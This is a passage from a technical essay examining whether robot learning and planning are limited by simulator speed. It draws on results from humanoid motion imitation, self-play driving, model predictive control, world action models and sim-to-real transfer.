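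Their detailed timings of one training program isolate the effect better. The program used *soft actor-critic*, an algorithm that stores experience and reuses it many times. Each round of 2,048 simulated steps took 136 milliseconds, and 99.5% of the work of collecting experience happened while the graphics card was busy with updates. An infinitely fast simulator would have shortened the round by about 1% at most.

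In an older version of the program, each round took 211 milliseconds, and the part that collected experience was idle for 103 of them. Some of the difference between the older and newer versions came from updates that happened to run faster in the newer trace. In a more controlled comparison, changing how the data was stored and moved cut total training time from 101 seconds to 85, with no change to the physics.

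Jia and colleagues also connected their training program to MuJoCo Warp, the engine for graphics cards described earlier. The rounds took longer because simulation and learning had to share the same card. The share of time that simulation takes therefore depends partly on how engineers organize the work. The researchers limit their conclusion to rigid robots on a single workstation. They expect smaller gains where a policy learns from camera images, since rendering and image processing may take most of the time.

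### Why more parallel scenes help less and less

When simulation is the slow part of learning, running more scenes at once on additional graphics cards raises the total simulation speed. But all the scenes in one round use the same policy, so the results of one can't improve behavior in the others.

The extra scenes give the algorithm a better estimate of how to change the policy. If the attempts are independent, the random error in that estimate shrinks with the square root of their number, so four times as many scenes halve the error. Once the error is small compared with the change, more scenes barely improve the update. The policy still changes only once per round, and PPO keeps each change small.

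Liao, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *SuperMimic*, measured how quickly the benefit of adding graphics cards fades. They used PPO to train a simulated humanoid robot to copy 40 recordings of human movement, with 8,192 scenes on each card. They scored the policy by the fraction of the maximum reward it collected, which is low for a robot that falls early. In 18 hours, PPO reached 0.60 on one card, 0.70 on four and 0.72 on eight. A higher score was possible, since another method, described below, reached 0.82 on one card in 1.2 hours.

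The PPO settings came from earlier work, and tuning them for eight cards might have increased the gain from the extra hardware. Even so, anyone judging progress by aggregate speed would have expected eight cards to give nearly twice the benefit of four.

Learning also takes a minimum time that parallel hardware cannot reduce. Suppose the robot cook needs 1,000 successive corrections to its policy, and each correction requires the result of a ten-minute omelette. At a single-world speed of 1, that takes 10,000 minutes, or about a week, whether the team simulates a hundred kitchens or a million. At a single-world speed of 10, it takes less than 17 hours. The soufflé argument of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders therefore applies inside the simulator too, and the speed of a single scene matters for learning as well as for planning.

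But a simulator lets a team break up a long task in ways a real kitchen does not. The team can start one scene with raw eggs and another with a half-set omelette, and practise both stages at once. Liao and colleagues did something similar with recordings of human movements. They divided the recordings into one-second pieces and started 40% of new attempts mostly at the pieces where the policy was scoring worst.

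An algorithm also doesn't have to wait for the end of an attempt to update its policy. It can train a second network, called a *critic*, to estimate how much reward will follow from a given state, and use that estimate in the update. Liao and colleagues based each policy update on predictions covering only 32 steps, or 0.64 seconds of movement, and used the critic to estimate the reward after that. These methods shorten the wait for each correction, but they work only if the starting states are realistic and the critic's estimates are good. Recordings can supply the starting states for a dance, but for a task that nobody has yet managed, the robot may have to reach the later stages before it can practise them.

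### Learning more from each simulated step

The method that reached 0.82 on one graphics card came out of an attempt to match a much larger project. *SONIC* (2025) describes a policy that lets the Unitree G1 humanoid robot reproduce a wide range of human movements. Its developers trained it on 100 million frames of recorded motion, using 128 graphics cards for seven days. Liao and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, report that they surpassed that policy's score on a large set of movements after three hours of training on one card.

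The difference lies mainly in what the algorithm learns from each step. PPO treats the simulator as a black box. It varies the robot's actions at random and makes the ones that scored better than expected more likely. When a movement goes well, PPO can't directly determine which of the robot's 29 joints were responsible, or whether a slightly stronger push would have been better, so it has to average over many attempts.

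A *differentiable* model answers such questions by calculation. Its equations allow the algorithm to compute how a small change in any motor command would alter each later state, and so the score. Many physics engines can't supply these derivatives, and sudden contacts, such as a foot hitting the floor, make them hard to use. Liao and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to imitate the engine and took the derivatives from the network. Their training program repeats three steps:

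1. The current policy controls 4,096 simulated robots in MuJoCo Warp, and the program stores what they did and what happened.
2. The network, a world model, learns from this record to predict the next state from the current state and action. It has to predict eight steps in a row from its own previous predictions, which trains it to correct its own errors.
3. The policy acts inside the world model for 32 steps. The algorithm then works backwards through those steps to calculate how each part of the policy should change.

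Leaving out a factor for the chance that the attempt has already ended, the policy changes so as to increase:

J = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γ³¹r₃₂ + γ³²V

Here r₁ to r₃₂ are the predicted rewards, V is the critic's estimate of the reward that comes afterwards, and γ, set to 0.99, gives slightly less weight to later rewards.

The next table compares the runs on 129,514 recorded movements. A movement counts as failed if the robot's hips deviate too far from the recording in height or tilt.

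| Policy | Graphics cards | Training time | GPU-hours | Failed movements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SONIC | 128 L40 | 168 hours | 21,504 | 179 |
| SuperMimic, short run | 1 H100 | 3 hours | 3 | 25 |
| SuperMimic, long run | 2 H100 | 9.8 hours | 19.6 | 0 |

The short run used about one seven-thousandth of SONIC's GPU-hours. The comparison isn't quite fair, because an H100 is up to 5.5 times as fast as an L40 at the arithmetic that neural networks use most, and SONIC trained on 2.3 times as much recorded motion. After dividing by both factors, the gap is still more than 500-fold.

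A more serious objection is that the two projects had different aims. SuperMimic was tested on the same 129,514 movements it trained on, with the same rule for failure, so its success doesn't show that the policy can copy a movement it has never seen. SONIC was tested on unseen movements, both in simulation and on the physical robot. The table therefore supports only the narrower claim that SuperMimic learned a given set of movements using far fewer resources.

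The smaller experiment, with 40 recordings, is better evidence for the method because PPO and SuperMimic used the same movements, rewards and policy size, and both got their experience from a simulator. SuperMimic did better after 1.2 hours on one card than PPO did after 18 hours on eight.

Part of this gain comes from speed, since the world model runs more than ten times as fast as MuJoCo Warp at the usual number of parallel scenes. To separate the effect of speed from that of the learning algorithm, Liao and colleagues also ran PPO inside the world model, on recordings of walking and running. SuperMimic matched PPO's best score there with about one sixty-fourth as many simulated steps. Both used the same world model, so this advantage had to come from what the algorithm learned at each step.

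The world model still gets all its data from the physics engine, so it reproduces the engine's mistakes. The task also suits the model unusually well, because all the movements involve the same body on flat ground. Liao and colleagues removed nearly all the recordings that involved stairs, chairs or other objects. The model's prediction error stayed about the same as the recordings grew from 1 hour to 264. On the physical robot, they demonstrate four movements, including a side roll and a 360-degree flip. In a kitchen, each new object would behave differently, so the model would probably need much more data.

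A shortage of simulated experience didn't make training expensive, at least for copying human movements. SONIC used a great deal of simulated experience, and SuperMimic got a comparable result on its own training set with less, by making better use of it.

### Cars that learn from copies of themselves

Outside legged robots, simulated practice has been most successful in driving, where learning by trial and error on real roads would be dangerous. A simulated car needs other drivers to react to, and in *self-play* the same policy drives all the cars in a scene. *TerraZero* (2026) explains that the traffic then becomes more competent as the policy improves, so the practice gets harder without anyone designing harder lessons.

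Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a policy in this way over 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving. Using one computer with eight graphics cards, their simulator, Gigaflow, generated 42 years of driving per hour and trained the policy on it, an aggregate speed of about 368,000 times real time. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) gives the training time as ten days. At the stated rate, ten days produce about 10,000 years of driving. Covering 1.6 billion kilometres in that time implies an average speed of 18 kilometres an hour, which is plausible for city traffic.

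To collect as much experience on real roads in a year, a company would need 10,000 cars driving day and night, with a policy that at first crashes constantly. The second premise, that real experience arrives at one second per second, describes an obstacle here, and simulation removed it at modest cost. The training needed a high total speed across all the simulated cars, but no single one had to run much faster than a real car.

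Although it trained on no human driving, the policy achieved the best results so far on three driving benchmarks. It also outperformed earlier systems in recorded real traffic among human drivers. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* reports that it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents in long simulated tests. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) gives the same result as more than 3 million kilometres between collisions or departures from the road.

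*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres for human drivers in the United States, and one crash per 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco. The policy's simulated figure looks better, but the comparison is weak. The simulated figure includes minor collisions that drivers would never report to the police, which makes the policy look worse. However, the surrounding cars were copies of the policy, and their shared habits made the driving easier. *TerraZero* adds that the cars also responded to their controls in the same way, and that the maps were artificial.

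Later work confirms that the choice of traffic matters. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* trained policies by self-play for 100 billion steps, counting each car's steps separately. It tested them among copies of themselves and among cars that followed a simple standard formula for keeping their distance from the car ahead. Longer training did not close the gap between the two results. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues had avoided much of this problem by varying the reward during training so that some simulated drivers were in effect more cautious or more aggressive than others, which helps more than ten times as much practice among identical drivers.

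Training on a greater variety of roads also helps, though with diminishing returns. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) trained policies on different numbers of maps. The runs below used no human data.

| Maps used in training | Driving score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.312 |
| 100 | 0.598 |
| 1,000 | 0.868 |
| 10,000 | 0.891 |
| 50,000 | 0.908 |

Increasing the number of maps from 10 to 1,000 raised the score by 0.556, while increasing it from 1,000 to 50,000 raised it by only 0.040. With only 100 maps, adding 30 minutes of recorded human driving raised the score from 0.598 to 0.722. Adding three hours instead raised it only to 0.658.

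A fast simulator isn't enough to repeat Gigaflow's success. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* describes an attempt to reproduce the approach with PufferDrive, another fast driving simulator, as a step towards using such a policy in Tartu, Estonia. The resulting policies did not perform as well as Gigaflow's.

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) found that the learning method can also matter more than the simulator when a car learns from images. It compared ordinary reinforcement learning with DAgger, in which the learner drives and a teacher policy supplies the action it would have taken in each situation. In the same simulator, DAgger passed a driving score of 60 in roughly one three-thousandth as many steps. Because DAgger needs a competent teacher from the start, this reduction applies only when another policy can already drive. The developers still had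 to adapt the learner's policy to real camera images, using pairs of simulated and real views of the same scenes.

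## Whether planning needs a simulator that runs ahead of events

A slower simulator would have delayed the training of the walking and driving policies but not their later use. A planner, however, has to finish its rollouts before it acts. The third premise, that this requires a simulator faster than real time, is true for some decisions, but for many others a simulator slower than real time is enough.

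### Forecasts and hypothetical actions

Some predictions concern a process that is already under way, such as oil heating in a pan that will start to smoke in 60 seconds. A simulator running at twice real time takes 30 seconds to reach that point, which leaves 30 seconds to turn down the heat. At exactly real time, it reaches that point only when the oil starts to smoke. If s is the single-world speed (the real-time factor of one scene), a forecast of an event H seconds away leaves H × (1 − 1/s) seconds to react, so s has to be greater than 1.

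Other predictions concern an action the robot has not yet taken, such as flipping the omelette. The flip won't start until the robot decides on it, so computing the flip can take longer than performing it, as long as the result arrives before the decision is due. The Hacker News argument about dealing with people doesn't apply to every plan, because it was about forecasting people who keep acting while the machine computes.

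### How fast the simulator has to be

The *lead time*, L, is the time between the moment a decision can first be considered and the moment it must be made. The *horizon*, H, is how far ahead each rollout looks. A planning program often searches in rounds: it compares a batch of candidate plans, keeps the better ones and tries variations of them. The rollouts within a round can run side by side, but each round needs the results of the one before. With k rounds, the program has to simulate kH seconds in sequence, which takes kH/s seconds of computing. This must not exceed L, so:

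single-world speed ≥ kH / L

If the search uses N rollouts in all, the computer has to produce NH simulated seconds within the lead time:

aggregate speed ≥ NH / L

A robot that looks one second ahead every 0.02 seconds and compares 100 candidates in one round needs a single-world speed of 1/0.02, or 50, and an aggregate speed of 5,000. The fastest simulator in the GPUSimBench test of robot arms far exceeded that aggregate speed, but it ran so many scenes at once that its single-world speed was only 0.85. At that speed, a one-second rollout would take about 59 times the 0.02 seconds available.

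Suppose a crew has an hour before a crane starts a ten-minute lift to put a turbine in place, and a program uses that hour to search for a good way to do the lift. If the program searches in three successive rounds, it needs a single-world speed of only 3 × 10/60, or 0.5 times real time. If it tries 100 versions in each round, it needs an aggregate speed of 50, which the crew can get by running 100 simulations side by side at half real speed.

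The condition assumes that the scene will look the same when the decision is due. A turbine on the ground stays put, but an egg goes on cooking. The program then has to simulate the L seconds before the decision as well, to find out what state its rollouts should start from. That adds L simulated seconds to the sequence:

single-world speed ≥ 1 + kH / L

If the robot has ten seconds to decide whether to tilt the pan and looks five seconds ahead in one round, the required speed rises from 0.5 to 1.5. For the robot that decides every 0.02 seconds, it rises only from 50 to 51. The third premise is therefore correct for planning when the scene changes noticeably before the decision or when the rollouts add up to more time than the robot has, but wrong when the scene stays still and the lead time is long.

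### Planning with a physics engine

Engineers commonly plan for moving robots with *model predictive control*, in which the robot makes a new plan after every action or every few actions. Agboh, Ruprecht and Dogar (2019), in *Combining Coarse and Fine Physics for Manipulation using Parallel-in-Time Integration*, used it to push an object across a table and around an obstacle. A typical version works as follows:

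1. The robot measures where it and the objects are.
2. The program takes its previous plan and makes many slightly different versions of it.
3. A simulator computes a rollout for each version.
4. The program gives each rollout a cost. In the pushing task, the cost rises if the object comes near the obstacle, falls off the table or ends up far from its goal.
5. The program changes the plan to resemble the cheaper versions, and repeats steps 2 to 4 if there is time.
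6. The robot carries out the first action, discards the measurement it started from and returns to step 1.

Looking again after each action lets the robot correct for a wrong prediction before the error grows.

*Sumo* (2026) describes a planner for robots that move about and handle objects at the same time. It computes 32 rollouts of 1.5 seconds each, using MuJoCo on an ordinary desktop processor, and finishes within the 50 milliseconds between updates (a control rate of 20 Hz). By the lead-time condition, that takes a single-world speed of at least 30 and an aggregate speed of at least 960. The planner searches over instructions for a trained policy, which runs inside each rollout and works out the movements. This leaves fewer quantities to search over than if the planner chose every motor command. The developers chose the desktop processor because a quick new plan is often more useful than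 a better one that arrives later. They consider graphics cards more promising for searches with hundreds or thousands of rollouts.

Planners of this kind also work on physical robots. *Real-World Deployment of Massively Parallel Sampling-Based MPC for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) reports a Franka arm pushing a T-shaped block into position. MJX, the version of MuJoCo for graphics cards and similar chips, computed the rollouts. The limited number of rollouts became a problem when the researchers used some to test different assumptions about the physics. Varying the assumptions about how contact begins gave useful information, but varying the general physical parameters gave too weak a signal in the time between plans.

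In *Whole-Body Model-Predictive Control of Legged Robots with MuJoCo*, Zhang, Howell and colleagues (2025) used a method that makes small changes to the robot's state and commands, measures their effects in MuJoCo and calculates an improved plan from the results, without needing random candidates. It ran in real time on a four-legged robot, which also walked on two legs, and on a full-sized humanoid. Current physics engines therefore already meet the lead-time condition for rigid robots over short horizons.

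Agboh and colleagues found a limited way to speed up a single rollout with extra processors, even though each step depends on the one before. MuJoCo took 668 milliseconds to simulate an eight-second push, about 12 times faster than real time. A crude model, in which the object moves along with whatever is pushing it and turns a little, took 7 milliseconds. They used the crude model to guess where the object would be at several points during the push. MuJoCo then simulated the stretches between those points simultaneously, and the program used the results to correct the guesses.

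With four stretches and one correction, the gain is at most fourfold. This setting produced a motion similar to MuJoCo's in a quarter of the time, and a second setting produced a practically indistinguishable one in half the time. The planner succeeded as often as it did with MuJoCo alone. A team with spare processors can therefore give up some aggregate speed to simulate a single world faster.

### Planning with learned world models

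A physics engine needs the shape and position of everything in the scene. A learned world model can start from a camera image instead, but until recently such models planned slowly. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a model, V-JEPA 2-AC, that learned from about 62 hours of video of a Franka robot arm how the arm's movements change what a camera sees. It predicts an internal code for the next image without drawing the image.

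The goal is also an image, for example of a cup in its new place. The planner samples 800 actions, predicts the result of each and keeps those whose results are closest to the goal. It then samples new actions around these, for ten rounds in all. Choosing an action this way takes 16 seconds on one RTX 4090 graphics card. Cosmos, a video generator that the researchers adapted for the same purpose, took four minutes per action with only 80 samples in each round, or about 150 times as long per sample.

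The researchers also tested Octo, a policy that imitates recorded actions without planning. The table gives the results from the laboratory where they tested all three, with ten trials for each task.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Cosmos | Octo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a target | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 60% | 0% | 10% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 0% | 10% |
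| Pick up and place a box | 50% | 0% | 10% |

V-JEPA 2-AC planned with a simulator slower than real time. In its training videos, one action covers a quarter of a second, so ten rounds in sequence simulate 2.5 seconds of movement in 16 seconds of computing, a single-world speed of about 0.16. The slowness did not harm the outcome because the cup stayed where it was. However, planning the 18 actions of a pick-and-place attempt would take nearly five minutes, or over an hour with Cosmos.

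The comparison with Octo is less clear than it looks from the numbers, because the systems also differ in training and design. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before choosing one that worked well for V-JEPA 2-AC. They also gave it intermediate goal images in the pick-and-place tasks, since it planned only one action ahead.

A faster simulator only partly helps a planner look further ahead, because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. If there are ten options at each step, there are 1,000 three-step plans and 10,000 four-step plans. A simulator ten times as fast would then let an exhaustive search look at most one step further, since longer plans also take longer to simulate. Practical planners therefore need a good way to choose which plans to simulate.

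The fastest planners of 2026 get much of their speed that way. In *Fast-JEPA*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared several planners on four simulated tasks, including pushing a T-shaped block and steering through a doorway. LeWM, an earlier world model that simulates each candidate plan step by step, took 730 milliseconds per plan and succeeded in 82.4% of attempts. Fast-JEPA took 11 milliseconds and succeeded in 96.5%. Each of its plans covers 25 actions, or between 1 and 2.5 seconds of movement.

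Fast-JEPA saves time in two ways. A network trained on recorded actions first proposes a plan, and the search tries only variations of it. The world model then predicts the state at the end of each candidate plan in a single calculation, whereas LeWM would work through the plan in stages. Comparing 129 candidates over five stages would take 645 predictions if each stage were predicted in turn, but Fast-JEPA needs only 133, including four that help construct the proposal. Direct prediction also weakens the lead-time condition, which assumes that computing time grows with the horizon, because it takes about as long for a long plan as for a short one.

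The proposal contributed more than the search. Success fell only from 96.3% to 93.8% when the researchers switched off the search and carried out the proposal unchanged, but it fell to 68.2% when they kept the search and removed the proposal. *LeWAM* (2026) reports similarly small gains from extra search. On the block-pushing task, success stopped improving after five rounds of refinement while planning time kept rising, and using more than eight candidates brought no consistent gain. *WA-JEPA* (2026) describes a planner that refines a single proposal instead of a population of candidates. A faster simulator would do little for planners like these on tasks they already handle well.

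### When the scene doesn't wait

Zhang, Yu and colleagues also measured how much slow planning hurts performance. In one set of tests, the goal or the doorway moved during the attempt. In another, planning and moving together had to fit within a limit of 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. The table includes two versions of a model called INTACT with the same trained weights, only one of which searches.

| Planner | Time per plan | Standard tasks | Moving goal or doorway | Time limit |
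|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 730 ms | 82.4% | 1.8% | 12.3% |
| INTACT, with search | 127 ms | 96.3% | 35.3% | 58.8% |
| INTACT, without search | 26 ms | 95.6% | 56.3% | 75.3% |
| Fast-JEPA | 11 ms | 96.5% | 73.8% | 87.7% |

The times are for the standard tasks. Searching for a better plan raised INTACT's success rate by less than one percentage point when the scene stayed still during the search. When the scene kept moving, searching lowered the success rate by 21 points, because the delay did more harm than the better plan did good.

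However, the time limits were severe, and the developers of the fastest planner chose them. In three of the four tasks, the limit was exactly the time that 25 actions take, and the goal was 25 recorded actions away. LeWM's first plan for pushing the block took as long as nearly eight of those actions. Speed also does not explain all of Fast-JEPA's lead. Fast-JEPA is only 15 milliseconds faster than INTACT without search, less than half the duration of the shortest action, so its plans were probably better as well.

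### Policies that act without predicting

The main objection to applying the third premise to planning is that a robot with a trained policy may not need to simulate anything when it acts.

*Sample-Efficient Learning of Nonprehensile Manipulation Policies via Physics-Based Informed State Distributions* (Pinto, Mandalika and colleagues, 2018) describes an early experiment in which a policy was trained to push an object through clutter. In three simulated settings, the policy succeeded in 92% to 100% of attempts. A plan made once and followed without looking again succeeded in 0% to 6%, and a controller that tried to keep the object on the planned path succeeded in 8% to 78%. Unlike model predictive control, neither alternative made new plans along the way, so the experiment mostly shows the value of reacting to what happens. Planning also helped to train the policy, because starting some practice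 attempts from points along a planned path made learning up to five times faster.

Experiments from 2026 test the objection more directly by switching off prediction in robot models that normally predict the future. These *world action models* start from a video generator and learn to predict both the coming images and the robot's next actions. Most generate the images by cleaning up random noise over several passes through a large network, which takes most of the computing time.

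In *Fast-WAM*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) built four versions of one such model. Two predicted future images while the robot was working. The third learned to predict video during training but skipped the prediction at run time, and the fourth never learned to predict video. The table gives their success rates on RoboTwin, a set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots, and LIBERO, a set for a single arm.

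| Version | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts images and actions together | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Predicts images first, then actions | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| Predicts images only during training | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Never predicts images | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Switching off prediction at run time lowered scores by at most 0.9 percentage points on LIBERO and did not lower them on RoboTwin. Never learning to predict lowered scores much more. When a real robot folded towels, the version that never predicted images succeeded only 10% of the time, while the other three performed about equally well. The version that predicted images first had the highest success rate, but it needed 810 milliseconds to choose its next actions. The version that predicted only in training needed 190 milliseconds and finished the job sooner. Yuan and colleagues conclude that video prediction is valuable mainly because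 of what the model learns from it.

### What prediction still adds on unfamiliar tasks

The robots in those tests were doing tasks they had trained for. *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with the same architecture and then made the tasks less familiar. On the familiar LIBERO tasks, the model that predicted the future at run time succeeded 97.8% of the time, and the model that skipped this prediction succeeded 96.9% of the time, which agrees with the earlier result. The next table shows the results on the less familiar tasks. "Changed surroundings" covers differences such as new lighting, camera positions and object layouts.

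| Test | Full prediction | No prediction | One pass over noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed surroundings | 67.7% | 53.8% | 79.5% |
| Only 10 demonstrations per task | 97.0% | 88.5% | 97.2% |
| New tasks, no training data | 6.3% | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| New tasks, with video of them | 69.9% | 5.9% | 73.6% |
| Time per sequence of actions | 287 ms | 62 ms | 75 ms |

The gap was largest when the models had seen videos of a new task but no record of the robot commands that accomplish it. Both models could learn from the videos what the task looks like, but only the model with prediction could use that knowledge at run time, because the part that chooses its actions reads the part that represents the future.

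The last column of the table complicates the case for simulation, because Zhou and colleagues found that the model didn't have to finish its prediction. They ran the video network once over the random noise that it would normally turn into future images, and used the network's internal activity to guide the actions. With a model they had trained to predict in full, this first pass gave almost all the benefit, and the nine passes that turn the noise into clear images added at most 1.8 percentage points. They then trained a model, Simple-WAM, to work from that single pass, and it did better than full prediction on all four tests in the table.

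When Zhou and colleagues replaced the noise with zeros in a smaller test, success on new tasks with video fell from 97.2% to 9.8%. They think the network gives useful information only for the kind of input it was trained on. The single pass may well contain a rough prediction, but it doesn't compute step by step how the scene would unfold, so it isn't simulation in the sense used here.

On a real two-armed robot in changed surroundings, Simple-WAM succeeded 69.2% of the time, compared with 25.2% for the model without prediction. On a new task that both models had seen only on video, the rates were 87.8% and 10.0%. *iWAM* (2026) independently supports the shortcut. In simulation, a single run of the video network succeeded nearly as often as full prediction, with about one-sixth of the delay.

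Broader training may make up for some of what a model loses without prediction. Zhou and colleagues also tested π0.5, a policy that had learned from a large collection of robot data and predicts no video. It succeeded 84.4% of the time in changed surroundings, better than any model in the table, but only 9.4% of the time on the new tasks, and it could not learn from videos of them. All the world action models in the comparison used the same video generator, and none had learned from such a large collection of robot data, so the gap might be smaller for models that had.

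A robot can also keep full prediction without making every action wait for it. The model in *GlanceWAM* (2026) predicts a single image from a few seconds ahead in a separate process, while the robot keeps choosing actions using the latest predicted image. Choosing the actions takes 48 milliseconds. The predicted image is further in the future than the actions are, so the prediction can run more slowly. On a real robot, this model succeeded more often than π0.5 and the model of Yuan and colleagues that skips prediction.

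None of these experiments with world action models tests planning in the full sense, because the models predict one future and do not compare several. Other experiments provide evidence that comparison helps. V-JEPA 2-AC did better than Octo in a laboratory that did not appear in the robot recordings used to train either model. In *Locomotion on Constrained Footholds via Layered Architectures and Model Predictive Control* (2025), a four-legged robot had to cross a gap on small blocks. In simulation, the robot failed to reach the far side 80% of the time when it used a standard rule for placing its feet, but only once when it used a planner that compared possible footholds. The real robot crossed similar blocks by comparing just four options at a time.

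Planning also lets people change a robot's goals while it is running. Zhang, Howell and colleagues built an interface where users can adjust the planner's objective and see the robot's behaviour change immediately. A learned policy can respond to new instructions this way only if its training covered them.

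## Speed against accuracy

The fourth premise is that most tasks that matter lack a simulation that is both fast and accurate enough. Simulations of rigid objects are mostly fast enough already. One gaming graphics card can produce 31 hours of robot-arm practice per second, and current engines can keep pace with short-horizon planning. The limit could instead be accuracy, or the labour of building a simulated version of every kitchen, warehouse and workbench where a robot is supposed to learn.

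### The reality gap

Engineers call the difference between what a simulator predicts and what the real system does the *reality gap*. They use the same term for the performance that a robot loses because of it. Suppose a robot pushes a plate along a counter and lets go of it at speed v. The plate slides a further distance

d = v² / (2μg)

where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. At half a metre per second, the plate slides 4.2 centimetres if μ is 0.3 and 6.4 centimetres if μ is 0.2. A robot that practised with the first value on a counter that has the second will overshoot by about two centimetres, perhaps far enough to push the plate off the edge. A faster simulator would only repeat the mistake more often. Shorter time steps wouldn't help either, because the calculation is right and the friction value is wrong.

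Friction is one of several sources of error. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) adds that an object's shape and weight may be uncertain, that cameras and robots can differ from their specifications, and that cables and packaging deform in ways that simple models miss. World Labs generates three-dimensional scenes and is developing simulations for robotics teams, so it has an interest in describing the gap between simulation and reality as large and fixable. Errors also arise because real motors respond a little late, gears have some play, and cameras can't see the side of an object that the robot's fingers cover.

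Simulating soft materials requires a trade-off between speed and accuracy. The simulation of the silicone robot described earlier ran faster than real time only after engineers modeled the robot's body as a skeleton of beams. For rigid objects, much of the error comes from using the wrong values for their physical properties, and replacing these with measured values takes no extra computing time.

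### Measuring, randomising and rebuilding

*System identification* means measuring the real system and adjusting the simulator to match it. The team gives the real robot a known series of commands and records how it moves. The team then runs the same commands in the simulator and changes the parameters until the simulated robot moves the same way. If the plate in the example stops after 5.5 centimetres, the formula gives a friction coefficient of about 0.23.

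Some parameters are hard to separate through system identification. The force needed to push a block slowly across a table is μmg, where μ is the coefficient of friction and m is the block's mass, so the robot can learn only the product of the two from pushing. It would also have to lift the block to measure them separately. System identification also works better for the robot's own body, which stays much the same from day to day, than for objects it hasn't encountered yet.

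*Domain randomisation* accepts that the numbers are uncertain. Each simulated scene draws its parameters from a range, and the learning algorithm looks for the policy with the best average score:

choose the policy π that maximises the average of J(π, ξ) over ξ drawn from p

Here ξ is one set of parameters, p is the distribution from which the program draws them, and J is the policy's score in a scene with those parameters. If friction varies from 0.15 to 0.35, one long shove won't reliably put the plate in the right place. The policy does better by pushing gently, observing where the plate stopped and pushing again. If each push leaves an error equal to 30% of the remaining distance, a plate that starts ten centimetres from its target is three centimetres away after one push, nine millimetres after two and about three millimetres after three.

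Randomisation lets speed partly substitute for accuracy, because a fast simulator can cover many possible worlds when nobody knows which one matches reality. It works only if the real world lies within the simulated range, and it can't supply an effect that the simulator leaves out. For example, no choice of friction will make a rigid simulated finger bend. If the range is too wide, the policy may become so cautious that it performs badly everywhere.

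A third remedy is to copy the real scene. World Labs calls its version *real-to-sim-to-real*. The company acquired the technology in July 2026 with SceniX, a robotics and simulation company, and describes the process roughly as follows:

1. Record the robot, its sensors, the surroundings, the objects and some demonstrations of the task.
2. Reconstruct these as an interactive simulation that matches both what the robot sees and how the objects respond.
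3. Carry out the same actions in the simulation and in reality, and compare the results.
4. Vary the appearance, layout, clutter, physics and camera position to produce thousands of versions of the scene.
5. Train and test policies in those versions, then put them on the real robot.

The fourth step is domain randomisation, now centred on a real scene. World Labs says that building a simulation for each task has traditionally been costly and hard to scale. This makes labour part of the shortage, as Moravec expected in 1991.

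### Why walking transfers better than handling objects

In *MuJoCo Playground*, Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues (2025) trained policies in simulation and ran them on six kinds of robot. They simulated the physics with MJX and randomised physical properties, sensor noise or delays, depending on the task. None of the policies in the table below were trained further on the real robot. The training times for the walking robots are for flat ground only.

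| Robot and task | Training time | Result on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot: walking | 5 minutes | Walked on grass, concrete and indoor floors |
| Berkeley Humanoid: walking | Under 15 minutes | Followed commands on rigid, soft and slippery floors |
| Unitree G1 and Booster T1 humanoids: walking | Under 30 minutes | Walked and turned steadily indoors |
| LEAP hand: turning a cube to new positions | 30 minutes | Median of 3.5 successful turns before a failure, in 10 trials |
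| Franka arm: pushing a block to a set position | 10 minutes | Succeeded in 85.7% of 35 trials |
| Franka arm: lifting a small block, using a camera | 10 minutes | Succeeded in 12 of 12 trials |

The walking results have no success rates, so the comparison with handling is rough. Still, the same software and much the same remedies produced a robot that recovers from a kick outdoors and a hand that often gets stuck after a few turns. The hand made between one and 27 turns before failing. Over the ten trials, it completed 71 turns and failed at ten, a success rate of about 88% per turn. If every turn had that chance of success, a job needing ten turns in a row would work about 27% of the time.

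The perfect score for lifting is limited evidence of skill because it came from only 12 trials of a constrained task. The robot's hand always pointed down and moved only within a vertical plane, and the policy chose when to open and close the gripper. A policy that failed one time in five would still have about a 7% chance of succeeding in all 12 trials.

Walking suits simulation better than handling objects does. Most of the moving mass belongs to the robot, and its manufacturer knows the dimensions and weights. The feet touch the ground in a few places, usually from above, and an error of a centimetre rarely matters. If a foot slips, the next step can correct for it. A hand has to deal with an object that may be unfamiliar, through several contacts that slide and roll at once, and a mistake such as dropping an egg may be impossible to correct.

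The hand's failures fit this explanation. Most often, the cube got wedged between the fingers and the palm, and the policy stalled. Less often, the index finger and thumb locked together, which Zakka and colleagues attribute to bending in the low-cost hardware. They suggest more cameras and more accurate collision shapes as remedies, but do not list a faster simulator.

Nevertheless, the block-pushing result shows that an inaccurate simulator can still be useful. In the ball test described earlier, MJX misplaced small wooden cubes by nearly four centimetres on average. An arm trained with the same engine brought a real block to within 1.95 centimetres of its target in the median trial. The tasks are different, but the arm probably did better mainly because its policy received the block's position throughout and could correct its pushes, whereas nothing corrects a cube after a ball has hit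 it. The accuracy needed therefore depends on what the robot can observe and correct. It also depends on the task, since an error of two centimetres is acceptable when pushing a plate but too large when inserting a plug.

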